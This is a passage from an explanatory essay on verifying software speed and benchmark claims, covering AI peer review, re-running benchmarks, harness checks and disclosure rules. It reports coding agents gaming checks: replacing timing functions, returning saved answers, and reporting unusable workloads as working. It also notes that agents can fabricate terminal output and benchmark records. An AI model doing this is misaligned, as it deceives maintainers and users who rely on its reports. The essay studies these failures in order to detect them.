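| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Precise statistics and tidy tables | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

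Papers with implausibly large gains were accepted most often, at about twice the rate of real submissions. The table has no group of invented papers without these tricks, so it doesn't show how much each trick helped.

AI reviewers often accepted a paper even after noticing a problem with it. When o3 raised an integrity concern, it still gave an accepting score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the approach. For o4-mini the share was at least half, although it raised few concerns.

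The researchers then mixed 50 invented papers with 50 real ones and asked the models to identify which were invented. When this was its only task, o3 flagged 98% of the invented papers but also 84% of the real ones, so it was right only 57% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 67% when it also had to write a review, but the other two models caught none of the invented papers under that condition.

The experiment had no human reviewers, and people might have done no better with the same text. A carefully invented result can be consistent with everything else in a paper, just as an invented speed-up can be consistent with the rest of a README. The three models used as reviewers couldn't run code or see any logs, and all are now old.

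Newer models are much better at finding errors that do leave a trace in the text. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The share found ranged from 1% to 81% across twelve AI reviewers, one of which the researchers had built. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about unaltered papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Other language models made most of these judgements, with some help from automatic calculations.

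With a one-sentence request for a review, Claude Code wrote no scripts and found 42% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found 91%. It had the same tools both times, so a model that can run code won't necessarily do so.

Missing information is harder to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as a removed statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A model could similarly miss that a README omits a library's version. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments, about 50 per paper, which a user would have to sort through. Litvak didn't check how many were right.

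*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) is the closest test to checking a README against its repository. It tested whether 22 models could find mismatches between scientific papers and their code, such as a different formula or an undocumented step. The best models found only 46.7% of 92 real mismatches, though most of what they reported was correct. They had particular trouble with steps that were in the code but not in the paper.

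*Dude* (2026) attributes part of the problem to searching in only one direction. A model that starts from the paper misses what appears only in the code, while one that starts from the code reports many trivial details. Searching in both directions found more real mismatches with fewer false alarms. For the CSV library, a search that starts from the README might show that no script times library X, but it would miss the shortcut for twelve-column tables, which is visible only in the code.

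Missed errors and false alarms both matter to a reader. The language model that checked numbers in AI-written papers accepted 19 of 53 unsupported ones. An audit of the BadScientist study raised a false alarm about model names. The study was submitted to Agents4Science, a conference for papers with an AI as the main author, and Claude Code reviewed its files in October 2025. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), Claude Code rated the submission high risk, partly because the code used "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1". It said these models did not exist in OpenAI's public service "as of January 2025" and suggested asking the researchers whether the names were typos.

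All four models were real. OpenAI had released three of them in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and Zubeldia and colleagues later used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in their work. Claude Code had apparently relied on its training instead of looking the names up.

Other complaints in the audit seem fair. Claude Code reported that the submission linked to an outside site instead of including results, and that it had no code for calculating the acceptance rates. It marked the missing results and the supposedly non-existent models as equally critical, so a reader would have had to check each complaint separately. A README that compares the CSV library with a version of library X released last month could cause the same false alarm.

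## How to check a claim by running the software again

Running the software gives the reader a second number to compare with the one in the README. Careful timing can take hours to set up, but several of the false claims described so far would have failed a test that takes minutes. It therefore makes sense to go through the checks in order of cost and stop at the first serious failure:

1. Compare the number with physical limits.
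2. Read the harness.
3. Run a program that does nothing through the harness.
4. Remove the advertised feature and measure again.
5. Compare the outputs of the two versions.
6. Try a workload that the author did not choose.
7. Time both versions properly.

Precise timing is also of little use if the software fails the earlier checks. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a test of how well coding agents speed up software, therefore accepts a speed-up only after it passes correctness checks and an expert's review.

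### Physical limits

The hardware sets a minimum time for many tasks:

shortest possible time = data the program has to move ÷ highest rate the hardware allows

Suppose the README of the invented CSV library lists a time of 0.02 seconds for summing a column of the 500 MB table, starting with the file on disk. If the disk reads at most 5 GB per second, reading the file takes at least 0.1 seconds, so the timed run can't have read all of it from the disk. The same comparison exposed the impossible disk speed in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*.

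A second limit comes from the parts of a task that a change leaves alone:

largest possible speed-up = total time ÷ time of the unchanged part

If library X takes 4.5 seconds and spends 0.9 of them reading the file from disk, a library that reads the same file from the same disk can be at most 4.5 ÷ 0.9 = 5 times as fast, however quickly it processes the text.

This check catches caching and skipped work when they produce impossible results. A large speed-up does not prove a fault, because replacing a slow algorithm can make a program hundreds of times as fast on a big input. The check also misses any false number that is believable. The README's "3x faster" passes, and so would most numbers that a language model made up.

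### Reading the harness

A reader who opens the harness should check where timing starts and stops, whether both sides get the same input, whether the script calls library X, and what happens if an answer is wrong. Dan Luu found the altered test interface behind the FRE regex engine's score this way.

The software being measured also needs inspection, because it can interfere with the harness while it runs. *SOL-ExecBench* rejected 589 submissions of GPU code, or 14.5% of the total, after automatic checks during the runs and a code review by a language model. In 134 of them, the agent had replaced timing functions so they reported times that were too short. Another 67 returned saved answers. The most common trick, in 259 submissions, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required and convert the results back at the end.

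Reading the code can reveal a faulty measurement, a substituted metric or a stand-in for the rival library. It won't reveal problems that arise outside the code, such as an unlucky memory layout or a busy machine. How much it reveals also depends on the reader's skill.

### A program that does nothing

The simplest experiment is to replace the software with a program that returns immediately without giving an answer. It should score close to zero on an accuracy test, and the harness should reject it on a speed test.

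In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench, which tests how well agents handle customers' requests. It succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded on 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the harness counts an empty response to them as a success. The same problem exists on a smaller scale in the retail tasks. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a run that does nothing passes five of the 115 retail tasks.

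A test can still be useful when an agent that does nothing scores above zero, because doing nothing is sometimes correct, as when a ticket is non-refundable. But readers need to know the do-nothing score, because an agent that gets 45% on the airline tasks is only seven points better than one that does nothing.

Sometimes the scoring code is broken. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read the chapter it was supposed to summarise and then stopped. The harness's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the agent still received a perfect score.

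For the CSV library, the do-nothing program would return without opening the table. If the harness accepts it and prints a speed-up of 10,000, the harness isn't checking the sum. The do-nothing program's time also shows how much of each measurement is overhead. If it takes half a second, the libraries measured at 4.5 and 1.5 seconds really take 4 seconds and 1 second. The speed-up is then 4 instead of 3, so the overhead made the new library look worse than it is.

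Another check is to give the harness an answer that is almost right. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports such a test of τ-bench's scoring code. A recording of a successful run got full marks, but it got zero after a change to one database entry, and zero again after a change to the required answer. The scoring code could therefore distinguish correct results from incorrect ones, even though five tasks required no work.

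These tests catch a harness that doesn't check its results. They miss an unfair baseline, and they also miss tuning, because a program that looks up stored answers to the test questions gives correct answers.

### Removing the advertised feature

A project usually credits its result to some feature, such as a cache or a new way to organise data. A reader can test this by switching off the feature and running the benchmark again with everything else unchanged. If the score stays the same, the feature didn't produce it.

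MemPalace failed this test because switching on the rooms lowered its recall. The code already pointed to this result, since Dey and Viradecha found that the "palace" stores everything in one flat collection and its search function is 72 lines of ordinary database queries.

Removing one feature at a time can mislead when features depend on each other. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on optimising whole programs, reports a code change that made a program 1.01 or 6.4 times as fast, depending on another change. In an estimated 52% of the runs analysed, an optimisation's speed or correctness depended on other changes or on the build and runtime settings.

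Suppose the CSV library has two new features: it uses several threads, and it stores each column separately so that the threads don't have to wait for each other. The task takes 4.5 seconds with neither feature, 4.4 with only the threads, 4.3 with only the separate columns, and 1.5 with both. Removing either feature from the finished library loses almost the whole speedup, so each seems responsible for all of it, yet adding just one to the old library saves at most 0.2 seconds. Only measuring all four combinations shows that the features work together.

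Rerunning the benchmark with a feature removed can reveal that a real result has been given the wrong explanation, but it can't show that the result is real, because every run uses the same harness and workload.

### Comparing the outputs

A program can save time by doing less work, so the reader should run both versions on the same input and compare the outputs, which should normally be identical for whole numbers and text.

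Numbers with decimals need some tolerance. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, accept a result x if

|x − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

where a is a fixed allowance and r is a relative one. For sums, they make a at least as large as

ε × √n × largest reference value

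where n is the number of terms and ε is the relative rounding step of the number format. The formula uses √n instead of n because some rounding errors are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. With ordinary double-precision numbers, ε is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the sales column has ten million rows and adds up to one million dollars, a is at least 0.0000007 dollars. A total that is off by a cent would then be a real difference unless r is unusually generous.

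The test inputs also have to be able to reveal an error. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Someone who tests it only on negative numbers can't distinguish it from a function that always returns zero. They found that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct GPU kernels by 31 percentage points because its tests were incomplete. For the CSV library, useful inputs include empty cells, negative amounts and names containing commas.

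Different outputs are common and are not always errors. Qi and colleagues found differences in 24 of the 30 merged fixes they re-ran, and 10 of those differences were intended or harmless. One of the other 14 affected numbagg, a library for calculations on tables of numbers. The new version calculated covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, in a single pass over the data. This method subtracts two large and nearly equal numbers, which loses digits, and the error reached 13% when the values were far from zero.

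Comparing outputs catches skipped work and broken behaviour, but only on the inputs tested. It doesn't measure speed, so a change can pass and still make the program slower.

### A workload the author did not choose

A library with a shortcut for twelve-column tables could pass every check described so far. Running it on a workload from another source can expose the shortcut. *The benchmarkpocalypse* used such workloads to test search tools, and FRE lost by a factor of ten despite its reported win.

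The reader's own data is often the best workload, because the reader mainly wants to know how the software will perform on it. Otherwise, a third party's benchmark will do, provided the author hasn't tuned the software on it. It helps to choose the workload before seeing any times, since it is tempting to keep trying workloads until one gives the expected result.

The test inputs should vary in both size and content. For each test, Budanaz and colleagues generate new array sizes and values from secret starting numbers, and they use a different secret number for the final grade than for the scores agents see while working. Of the 18 merged fixes that passed Qi and colleagues' re-run, five were faster only at the larger workload sizes. For the CSV library, a reader could try tables with 5, 13 and 40 columns, some mostly text and some only a few kilobytes in size.

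This step catches tuning to particular inputs. It can still miss exploits in the harness, so timing both programs from outside with a simple script is safer.

### Timing the versions

Timing takes the most work to check, partly because a single fast run is easy to believe. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes an agent trying to speed up a program called SUM. Several gains disappeared under more careful measurement. Although earlier reviews had warned about warm-up and run order, a later change again looked promising because of one fast run. The review process then added a rule to the agent's main instructions that it must warm up both versions in the same way, alternate between them, start a fresh process for each run, check that the outputs match, and compare the medians and the spread.

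BELOW, a system that Sehgal and colleagues published in November 2026, adds controls for the person or agent doing the check. It re-runs pull requests that claim to make Python code faster. For each one, it installs the project as it was just before the change (the base) and with the change (the head), both with software packages from the date of the pull request.

A coding agent, Claude Code, then repairs any failed installation and writes a workload. It sees the code and the changed lines, but not the pull request's title, description or commit messages, or the claim itself. An agent that had read "85x faster" might write a test that favours the change, perhaps without anyone noticing. Sehgal and colleagues also move the project's history out of the agent's reach and check the record of its actions for attempts to look up the pull request.

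The harness doesn't rely on the agent's word that a workload is usable. It requires the workload to:

- run on both versions without a network connection
- execute at least 80% of the changed lines that can run, or 50% for very large changes
- take between 0.5 and 30 seconds on the base.

After three warm-up runs of each version, BELOW measures in rounds of base, head, base. The order matters because a machine's speed can drift. Suppose it gets 1% slower with every run, perhaps because it is heating up. If someone runs the base ten times and then the head ten times, the head will look nearly 10% slower even if the two are identical. In a round of base, head, base, the head run is in the middle, so a steady drift affects the head and the average of the two base runs equally. Qi and colleagues get the same benefit from the order base, head, head, base.

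The second base run also provides an A/A control. Any difference between the two sets of base runs must come from the machine or from chance. If they differ by 4%, a 3% improvement in the head is not evidence of a real improvement. Sehgal and colleagues excluded one pull request because its base runs differed by more than 5%. For the others, the ratio between the two sets ranged from 0.965 to 1.009.

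The base and head versions each get ten timing runs. The change counts as faster only if the median time falls by at least 5% and every head run is faster than every base run. If the versions were equally fast and the order of the times were random, the chance of meeting the second condition would be 1 in 184,756. The 5% threshold excludes differences that are consistent but too small to trust.

Both versions also need the same build settings. In *Accelerate Bench*, identical source code had speed-ups from 0.29 to 2.12 depending on how it was built and run. A reader who compiles library X for speed and the new library for debugging could easily conclude that a true claim is false.

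Timing the software again reveals small false gains, slowdowns and lucky runs. It doesn't show whether the author measured anything, because only a log of the original run can show that.

### Testing the stated reason

Of the 1,343 performance pull requests that Sehgal and colleagues collected, 86% named a mechanism for the improvement, such as storing results for reuse or reading a file only once. Each mechanism should leave traces in the processor or in the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a program reads a file once instead of 2,000 times, it should make fewer system calls, which are requests to the operating system. If it spends less time waiting for locks, the kernel's records should show shorter waits.

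Before measuring anything, Sehgal and colleagues listed the signals that each mechanism should change. They tested the list on pairs of small programs that differed in one respect, and nearly all the signals behaved as expected. BELOW then records the kernel's activity in separate runs, because recording slows a program down. A mechanism counts as present if at least one of its signals changes by 10% or more in the expected direction and every head run lies beyond every base run in that direction. The rule gave no false alarms in 1,796 tests comparing two sets of base runs.

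In the first batch of 150 pull requests, the agent produced usable workloads for 91, at about $0.37 per pull request. Nine dropped out later, mostly because their main changes were not in Python or the workload had missed the relevant code. The other 82 gave these results:

| | Faster | No clear change | Slower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed mechanism present | 28 | 3 | 3 | 34 |
| Claimed mechanism absent | 4 | 25 | 19 | 48 |
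| Total | 32 | 28 | 22 | 82 |

When a change made the program faster, the stated reason usually had some support. Part of that support is weak, though, because nearly any speed-up reduces the number of instructions the processor executes. Among the faster pull requests, the instruction count fell for 88% of the claimed mechanisms and 77% of the unclaimed ones. Kernel signals were more specific, appearing for 49% of claimed mechanisms and 29% of unclaimed ones. When only kernel signals count as evidence, the claimed mechanism was present in 14 of the 28 faster cases instead of all 28.

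One change to a project called iPhotron made it faster, but not for the reason given in the change's description. Copilot claimed that the change would avoid slow database queries and load items only when needed. The running time fell from 2.60 to 2.28 seconds, but the program made 261,258 system calls instead of 74,797 and read about two and a half times as much data. It also used 32 threads instead of 19, and its total processor time rose by 32%. The most likely explanation is that the new version did more work but ran more of it in parallel. The gain might disappear on a machine with fewer free cores.

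Another Copilot change worked as described. It made mlflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, transfer files in chunks. Read calls fell from 17,215 to 4,063 for the same amount of data, and running time fell by 18%.

These are early results. Up to 15 of the 82 pull requests came from one repository, and Sehgal and colleagues measured each pull request on a single machine. They plan to process all 949 eligible pull requests.

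### An example with ten timings per version

A reader has a sales table with 30 columns and wants to know whether the new CSV library is really three times as fast as library X. Both libraries return the same sum. The reader runs ten rounds in the order X, new, X, and gets these times in seconds:

| Round | Library X | New library | Library X again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.51 | 3.78 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 4.47 | 3.71 | 4.54 |
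| 3 | 4.55 | 3.76 | 4.48 |
| 4 | 4.49 | 3.83 | 4.57 |
| 5 | 4.61 | 3.74 | 4.56 |
| 6 | 4.50 | 3.69 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 4.46 | 3.77 | 4.52 |
| 8 | 4.53 | 3.90 | 4.60 |
| 9 | 4.58 | 3.72 | 4.49 |
| 10 | 4.51 | 3.76 | 4.52 |
| Median | 4.51 | 3.76 | 4.52 |

The two medians for library X differ by 0.2%, so the machine was steady. The new library's median is 17% lower, which exceeds the 5% threshold. Its slowest run took 3.90 seconds and library X's fastest took 4.46, so every run of the new library was faster than every run of library X. By BELOW's rule, the new library is faster.

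But the speed-up is 4.51 ÷ 3.76 = 1.2, not 3. Under Qi and colleagues' half-of-claim rule, the claim holds only partly. The reader then runs both libraries on the author's 12-column file and gets 4.5 seconds for library X and 1.5 for the new library. The author's measurement was accurate, but the result doesn't hold for wider tables. A fair verdict is "3x faster on the author's 12-column table and 1.2x faster on a 30-column table".

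Suppose a backup had started during round 8 and slowed the new library's run from 3.90 seconds to 4.60. Its median would still be 3.76, but one of its runs would be slower than most of library X's, so under BELOW's rule, the new library would no longer count as faster.

Budanaz and colleagues use a less strict method, the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of one version with every run of the other. Ten runs of the new library and the first ten of library X make 100 pairs, and the new library is faster in 91 of them. If the two were equally fast, that number would be about 50, and chance would produce a result this lopsided well under 1% of the time. The new library would therefore still count as faster. The Mann–Whitney test is less likely than BELOW's rule to miss a real gain on a noisy machine, but more likely to report a gain that isn't real.

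### When a re-run misleads

A developer whose claim fails can object that the checker used the wrong workload, and is sometimes right. In another iPhotron pull request, the agent Jules made the program use pre-generated thumbnails. BELOW's workload kept 500 unrelated files in the thumbnail folder, and the running time rose from 0.90 to 10.19 seconds. The new code made 12,294 calls to list folder contents, up from 294. This is a real weakness, but people with few other files in the folder might never notice it.

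Hiding the claim from the agent makes this problem worse. An agent that doesn't know what a change is for may test the wrong part of it, or call a function once when a cache helps only on the second call. The remedy is to run the author's workload as well, as in the CSV example. A failure on that workload counts against the claim itself, but if the change fails only on another workload that users could plausibly have, the claim is too broad.

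Some claims are hard to check by running the software. Of the 59 pull requests without a usable workload in BELOW's first batch, 13 needed an outside service, four needed a graphics processor, and 14 only added new code, so there was no old version to compare. The agent can write a stand-in for an outside service, but the stand-in shows only how many requests a program sends, not how long a real server takes to answer them. Chen and colleagues found a reference patch that failed on some machines because it needed processor instructions they lacked. In such cases the right verdict is "not checked", though the reader can still compare the number with physical limits and read the harness, neither of which requires special hardware.

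The results of automated re-runs therefore apply to software that is easy to build and run. Speed claims about databases, large systems or GPU programs may be either more or less reliable.

Agents that check claims also make mistakes. For 16 of the 150 pull requests, BELOW's agent reported a working workload, but the workload failed the harness's independent check. Without that check, about one in seven of the agent's reported successes would have been wrongly accepted. A manual review then found three workloads that never ran the code with the claimed mechanism, and Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others. Claude models both extracted the claims and wrote the workloads, so one model's misunderstanding could affect several steps. A planned human check of 300 pull requests has not yet taken place.

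Agents also vary from one attempt to the next. Budanaz and colleagues applied the idea of an A/A control to agents by giving the model Qwen3.8-27B the same optimisation task 20 times. The speed-ups ranged from 0.51 to 100. Writing a test workload is a different job, but it also leaves the agent many choices. If a verdict matters, it is worth asking a second agent to write its own workload independently, and reading both scripts if the results disagree.

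## What a project can publish so that others can check its numbers

Someone checking a speed claim often has to start by guessing the workload, because the author hasn't published it. The author can prevent much of this guesswork by publishing a record of the run along with the number.

### What belongs in the record

SPEC sums up its own disclosure rules in one sentence: a public result needs enough detail for someone else to reproduce it independently. For the invented CSV library, the README line "3x faster than library X" could become:

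> 3.0x as fast as library X 2.4 at summing one column of a 12-column, 500 MB table, and 1.2x as fast on a 30-column table. Method and raw results: benchmarks/sum-column.md

The linked file would contain the rest:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Command | `python bench.py --task sum-column --runs 30 --alternate` |
| Code | Version 1.0, commit 4e1f9c2 |
| Data | Two 500 MB tables, with download links and hashes |
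| Machine | Eight-core desktop processor (exact model), 32 GB of memory, Linux 6.8, tables already in memory |
| Baseline | Library X 2.4 from the public package, eight threads |
| Raw output | `results.json`, with all 120 times in the order they occurred |
| Settings tried | 12 combinations of thread count and buffer size for each library, compared on a third table |

Git, the system that stores the project's history, computes the commit identifier from the code, so the identifier still points to the same code after version 1.1 comes out. The hashes identify the data in the same way. A reader can use the ordered times to spot a slow warm-up or two clusters that the median hides.

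A project can easily leave out how many settings it tried. Suppose the two libraries are equally fast and each measurement has a standard deviation of 2%. The author tries 20 settings for the new library, keeps the fastest result and measures library X once. The new library will typically appear almost 4% faster (1.87 standard deviations) by luck alone. Luck had the same kind of effect when AgentSWE kept the best of five versions. Running the winning setting again removes that lead, but the comparison is still unfair because only the new library was tuned, and library X might have gained just as much from the same search.

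Nobody can be sure in advance which details of the machine matter. SPEC's rules give a hypothetical example in which a tester sees no reason to mention the operating system's manual pages. A new version of the system then installs two dozen other packages along with them, and each uses 2% of a processor. If testers discover after publication that a detail they left out matters, SPEC requires them to update the result.

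### Tables generated from result files

A person or a model that copies numbers into a README can mistype them or take them from the wrong run. A script can do the copying instead:

1. The harness writes every time to a result file, together with the commit, versions and settings.
2. A second script reads that file, computes the medians and the speed-up, and writes them into marked places in the README.
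3. Whenever someone proposes a change, an automated test runs the second script again and fails if the README doesn't match the result file.

A project can publish a script that generates the numbers in its README from the benchmark results. If a new run gives a speed-up of 2.6, the script changes the README to 2.6. If library X won't install and its times are missing, the script should stop with an error instead of filling in a zero. Such a script would have reported MemPalace's 442 correct results out of 450 as 98.2%, not 98.4%.

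SPEC requires testers to use its tools, which also generate the results page. Testers may correct the description of the machine afterwards, but SPEC forbids edits below a marked line in the raw file.

When a script generates a README's benchmark tables, the text around them can still go out of date. A claim such as "the fastest CSV library" can stay at the top even if new results contradict it. The script also publishes whatever the harness computes, including wrong results.

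### AutoMem's scoring bugs

AutoMem is another memory tool for language models. In *We Found Bugs in Our Own Benchmarks (The Real Numbers Are Better)* (2026), AutoMem's developer, Jack Arturo, describes two bugs in the program that scored the tool's answers on LoCoMo.

On questions about time, one bug made the program look for dates in the question, which usually contains a phrase like "last week", instead of in the answer. After Arturo fixed this, the score on these questions rose from 22.2% to 92.06%.

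The other bug raised AutoMem's score. For 446 of the 1,986 questions, more than a fifth of the total, the dataset has no answer in the field that the program read. The program compared AutoMem's responses to these questions with empty text, which always matched, so it marked all 446 correct.

The corrected overall score was lower than the old one, despite the post's title. Arturo writes that he prefers "an honest 89%" to an inflated 91%. The 89.27% covers only two of the ten conversations and leaves out the 446 questions. On the full test, AutoMem got 1,739 of 1,986 questions right, or 87.6%. Without the 446 questions, it got 1,312 of 1,540 right, or 85.2%, which is the fair figure to compare with 89.27%. Readers can calculate these scores because Arturo published the counts as well as the percentages.

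The score on the 446 questions is still doubtful. The questions appear to be LoCoMo's trick questions, but AutoMem labels them "complex reasoning". The language model GPT-4o now judges the responses without an answer key, and it accepted 427 of them. AutoMem also requests this judge by a name that OpenAI can reassign to a newer version, so the score could change even if AutoMem doesn't. The record for an accuracy test should therefore give a dated version of the judge, as Arturo recommends to anyone who wants exact repeats.

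By May 2026, AutoMem had moved its current claims to a page generated from files in its repository. This prevents copying errors, but it would not have caught either bug. Arturo found them by checking the results by category, where 22% and 100% stand out.

### Benchmarks on every change

AutoMem now runs a benchmark on every pull request that affects search or scoring. The two-conversation version takes two to three minutes, and the full test takes five to ten. In this practice, which developers call continuous benchmarking, an automated service runs the same tests with and without the change and reports the differences. Maintainers therefore get a measurement even if the author of the change didn't provide one.

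The company CodSpeed provides such a service. Its report *doc* covers a change that added an AI policy to the documentation of matrix-rust-sdk, a library for chat programs. Such a change shouldn't affect speed, so the report is in effect an A/A control. The overall difference across 50 benchmarks was 0%, but one test went from 47.6 to 46.9 milliseconds, an apparent gain of 1%. A maintainer of this project should therefore ignore a 1% gain in a single test.

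These results are steady partly because CodSpeed measured them on a simulated processor, which other programs on the same physical machine can barely affect. But a simulation shows little about time spent waiting for a disk or a network.

Ordinary timings on shared machines vary much more, and running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If each of 50 independent tests has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless changes will set off at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A project can avoid most false alarms by reacting only to slowdowns above 5%, but then twenty changes that each make the program 1% slower will together make it 22% slower without setting off an alarm. To catch this, the project can compare each change with the last release as well as the previous version. It also helps to run both versions on the same machine in alternating order.

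The service also has to compare the change with the right version. In a report on another project, CodSpeed warns that it used a different commit as the base and that the differences may include unrelated changes.

Developers also want results quickly. Zhao, Constable and colleagues built such a system for PyTorch at Meta and aimed for tests that finish in seconds instead of minutes or hours. Tests this short leave little time for warm-up and repeated runs, so a suspicious result needs a longer test.

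### Organisations that require evidence

Small projects decide for themselves what to publish, but some organisations require evidence before anyone can use the organisation's name with a result. SPEC requires it for processors, and the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) requires it for database systems, under rules that its *Submission Checklist* summarises. MLCommons requires it for MLPerf, its speed tests for AI hardware and software. The ACM, an association of computing researchers, awards badges to papers whose code and data meet the definitions in its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020).

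| | Who checks | What they check | Main cost | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC | A committee, if the tester wants a place on SPEC's website | Settings, machine description, raw results | The tester's time | The best of many compiler settings |
| TPC | A certified auditor or, for some tests, a board of members | Whether the run followed the test's specification | The audit and a fee of $500 to $2,500 | A fast result on a test unlike the buyer's work |
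| MLPerf | Competitors in the same round | Code, scripts and logs | Weeks of staff time | Faults that change the result by less than 2% |
| ACM badges | Other researchers | The authors' code and data | Weeks of reviewers' time | Code that later users can't run |

SPEC employs no independent auditor and assumes that the tester is honest. Review is optional, but any member can request the raw file behind a public result, and the tester has 10 working days to supply it. The file then becomes public. In SPEC's example, a company claims a score of 1,000, and the file shows that it used 50 chips. A competitor can then point out that its own machine scores 999 with 25 chips.

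Testers can't report their fastest run, because SPEC's tools use the median of three runs or the slower of two. But they may try as many compiler settings as they like beforehand. *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation Outcomes* (2024) criticises this freedom because processors are then compared without equivalent set-ups. Reviewers can also miss problems, such as the Intel optimisation that SPEC ruled out only later.

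The TPC has the strictest rule about who checks results. For its main database tests, the tester must contact an auditor before any measured run and get the auditor's letter of attestation before filing. Filing costs $2,500 for non-members and $1,250 for members. Competitors can also check results. The rules for an older test, in TPC's *Disclosure Requirements*, gave them sixty days to challenge a new result. The tester chooses the auditor, which is a weakness, but the choice is limited to people listed as certified in TPC's *Who We Are*.

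MLPerf's submitters have a motive to find faults in each other's work, and its 2024 rules require each of them to review at least one other entry. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. If discussion doesn't resolve it, the submitters vote, and they may vote on objections to their own entries. The example schedule allows about four weeks from submission to publication. MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, then publishes the code and results but keeps the deliberations and votes confidential.

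An MLPerf entry may also face an audit. Under the *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022), the auditor works on the submitter's machine, usually by remote access, chooses which tests to repeat, and expects results within about 2% of the originals. The auditor can also ask the submitter to damage the AI model slightly, for example by removing a layer. Accuracy should then drop sharply while speed stays about the same. If accuracy stays high, the software may be returning stored answers. An audit takes at least four hours and can take several days.

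People can also run MLPerf tests without submitting the results for review. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* then require them to disclose that the results are unverified.

ACM badges cover several levels of checking. The one for available materials requires no evaluation, according to SPLASH's *OOPSLA Artifacts* (2023). Under ACM's definitions, another team *reproduces* a result by getting it again with the authors' code and data, and *replicates* it by getting it again with code and data the team built itself. Reproduction can repeat a mistake in the authors' harness, whereas replication is much more likely to expose it.

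Even a badge for reproduced results may not confirm the exact number. SIGMOD, a database conference, expects reviewers to see the same overall behaviour, such as one algorithm running significantly faster than another, but not identical times on different hardware. A reviewer could therefore confirm that an algorithm is faster without confirming that it is three times faster. Checking submissions still takes considerable work. At OSDI, a conference on computer systems, two or three reviewers examined each of 49 submissions over five weeks, according to sysartifacts.

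A badge also doesn't guarantee that the code will run for the next person. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tried to reuse the materials of 97 papers from two security conferences and succeeded with 43. About 12% of the materials were missing or incomplete. Others needed resources that were hard to obtain or failed to run within an hour. Some of the papers dated from 2020, so age may explain some of the failures, and the original reviewers may well have got the same code to work.

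### Repository policies for AI-written changes

Ordinary software projects have also begun to set rules, mostly about who wrote the code. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found that 118 had AI policies for contributors. Of these, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required a person to oversee the work. They didn't count how many required measurements, and neither disclosure nor oversight shows whether a speed-up is real.

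Apache Fory's *AI Contribution Policy* is more demanding. Fory converts data into a form that programs in different languages can exchange, and speed is one of its main selling points. If a contributor used AI for a change to speed-critical code, the pull request must include benchmark results or evidence that nothing became slower. The contributor must run the checks personally or in the project's automated tests, and report the exact commands and results. Maintainers may close a pull request whose performance claims lack reproducible evidence.

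Other policies ask for more general evidence. Coder's *AI CONTRIBUTING* warns that the project will reject AI-assisted changes that lack proof of testing, such as terminal output for server changes. Autoware's *AI contribution policy* asks contributors to explain what they checked and how. In *Add contribution guidelines and issue/PR templates*, alexreinking (2026) proposed that Halide, a programming language for image processing, adopt a form with a section on performance impact. In the discussion, alexreinking found that coding agents label their commits in different ways and that users can turn the labels off. A rule that applies only to AI-written changes therefore depends on contributors admitting they used AI. Requiring measurements for every performance change would avoid that problem.

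Reviewers rarely ask for a measurement, and such rules at least mean they don't have to. But a language model can make up terminal output as easily as it can write a README.

### What an outsider can confirm

A coding agent could invent the whole record for the CSV library, including 120 times with realistic variation. The generated table would match the result file, and the medians would be correct. An outsider can still check some of the record without trusting the author:

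| Part of the record | An outsider can confirm | The author could still have invented or hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Commit and command | That the code exists and really calls library X | Whether anyone ran it |
| Data and baseline | That the files match their hashes and library X 2.4 is available | Whether the author tuned the software on this data |
| Machine | That the claimed speed is physically possible | Whether the run took place there |
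| Raw output | That the README's numbers follow from it | The times themselves, or runs left out |
| Settings tried | Very little | The real number |

An author can reduce the last column by running the benchmark on a service that keeps its own log, such as GitHub's automated tests. The log shows which commit ran and what it printed. The reader has to check the script as well as the log, because the author wrote the script and it can print a typed-in number. Times measured on shared machines are also noisy, so they are better for confirming a threefold speed-up than a 3% one.

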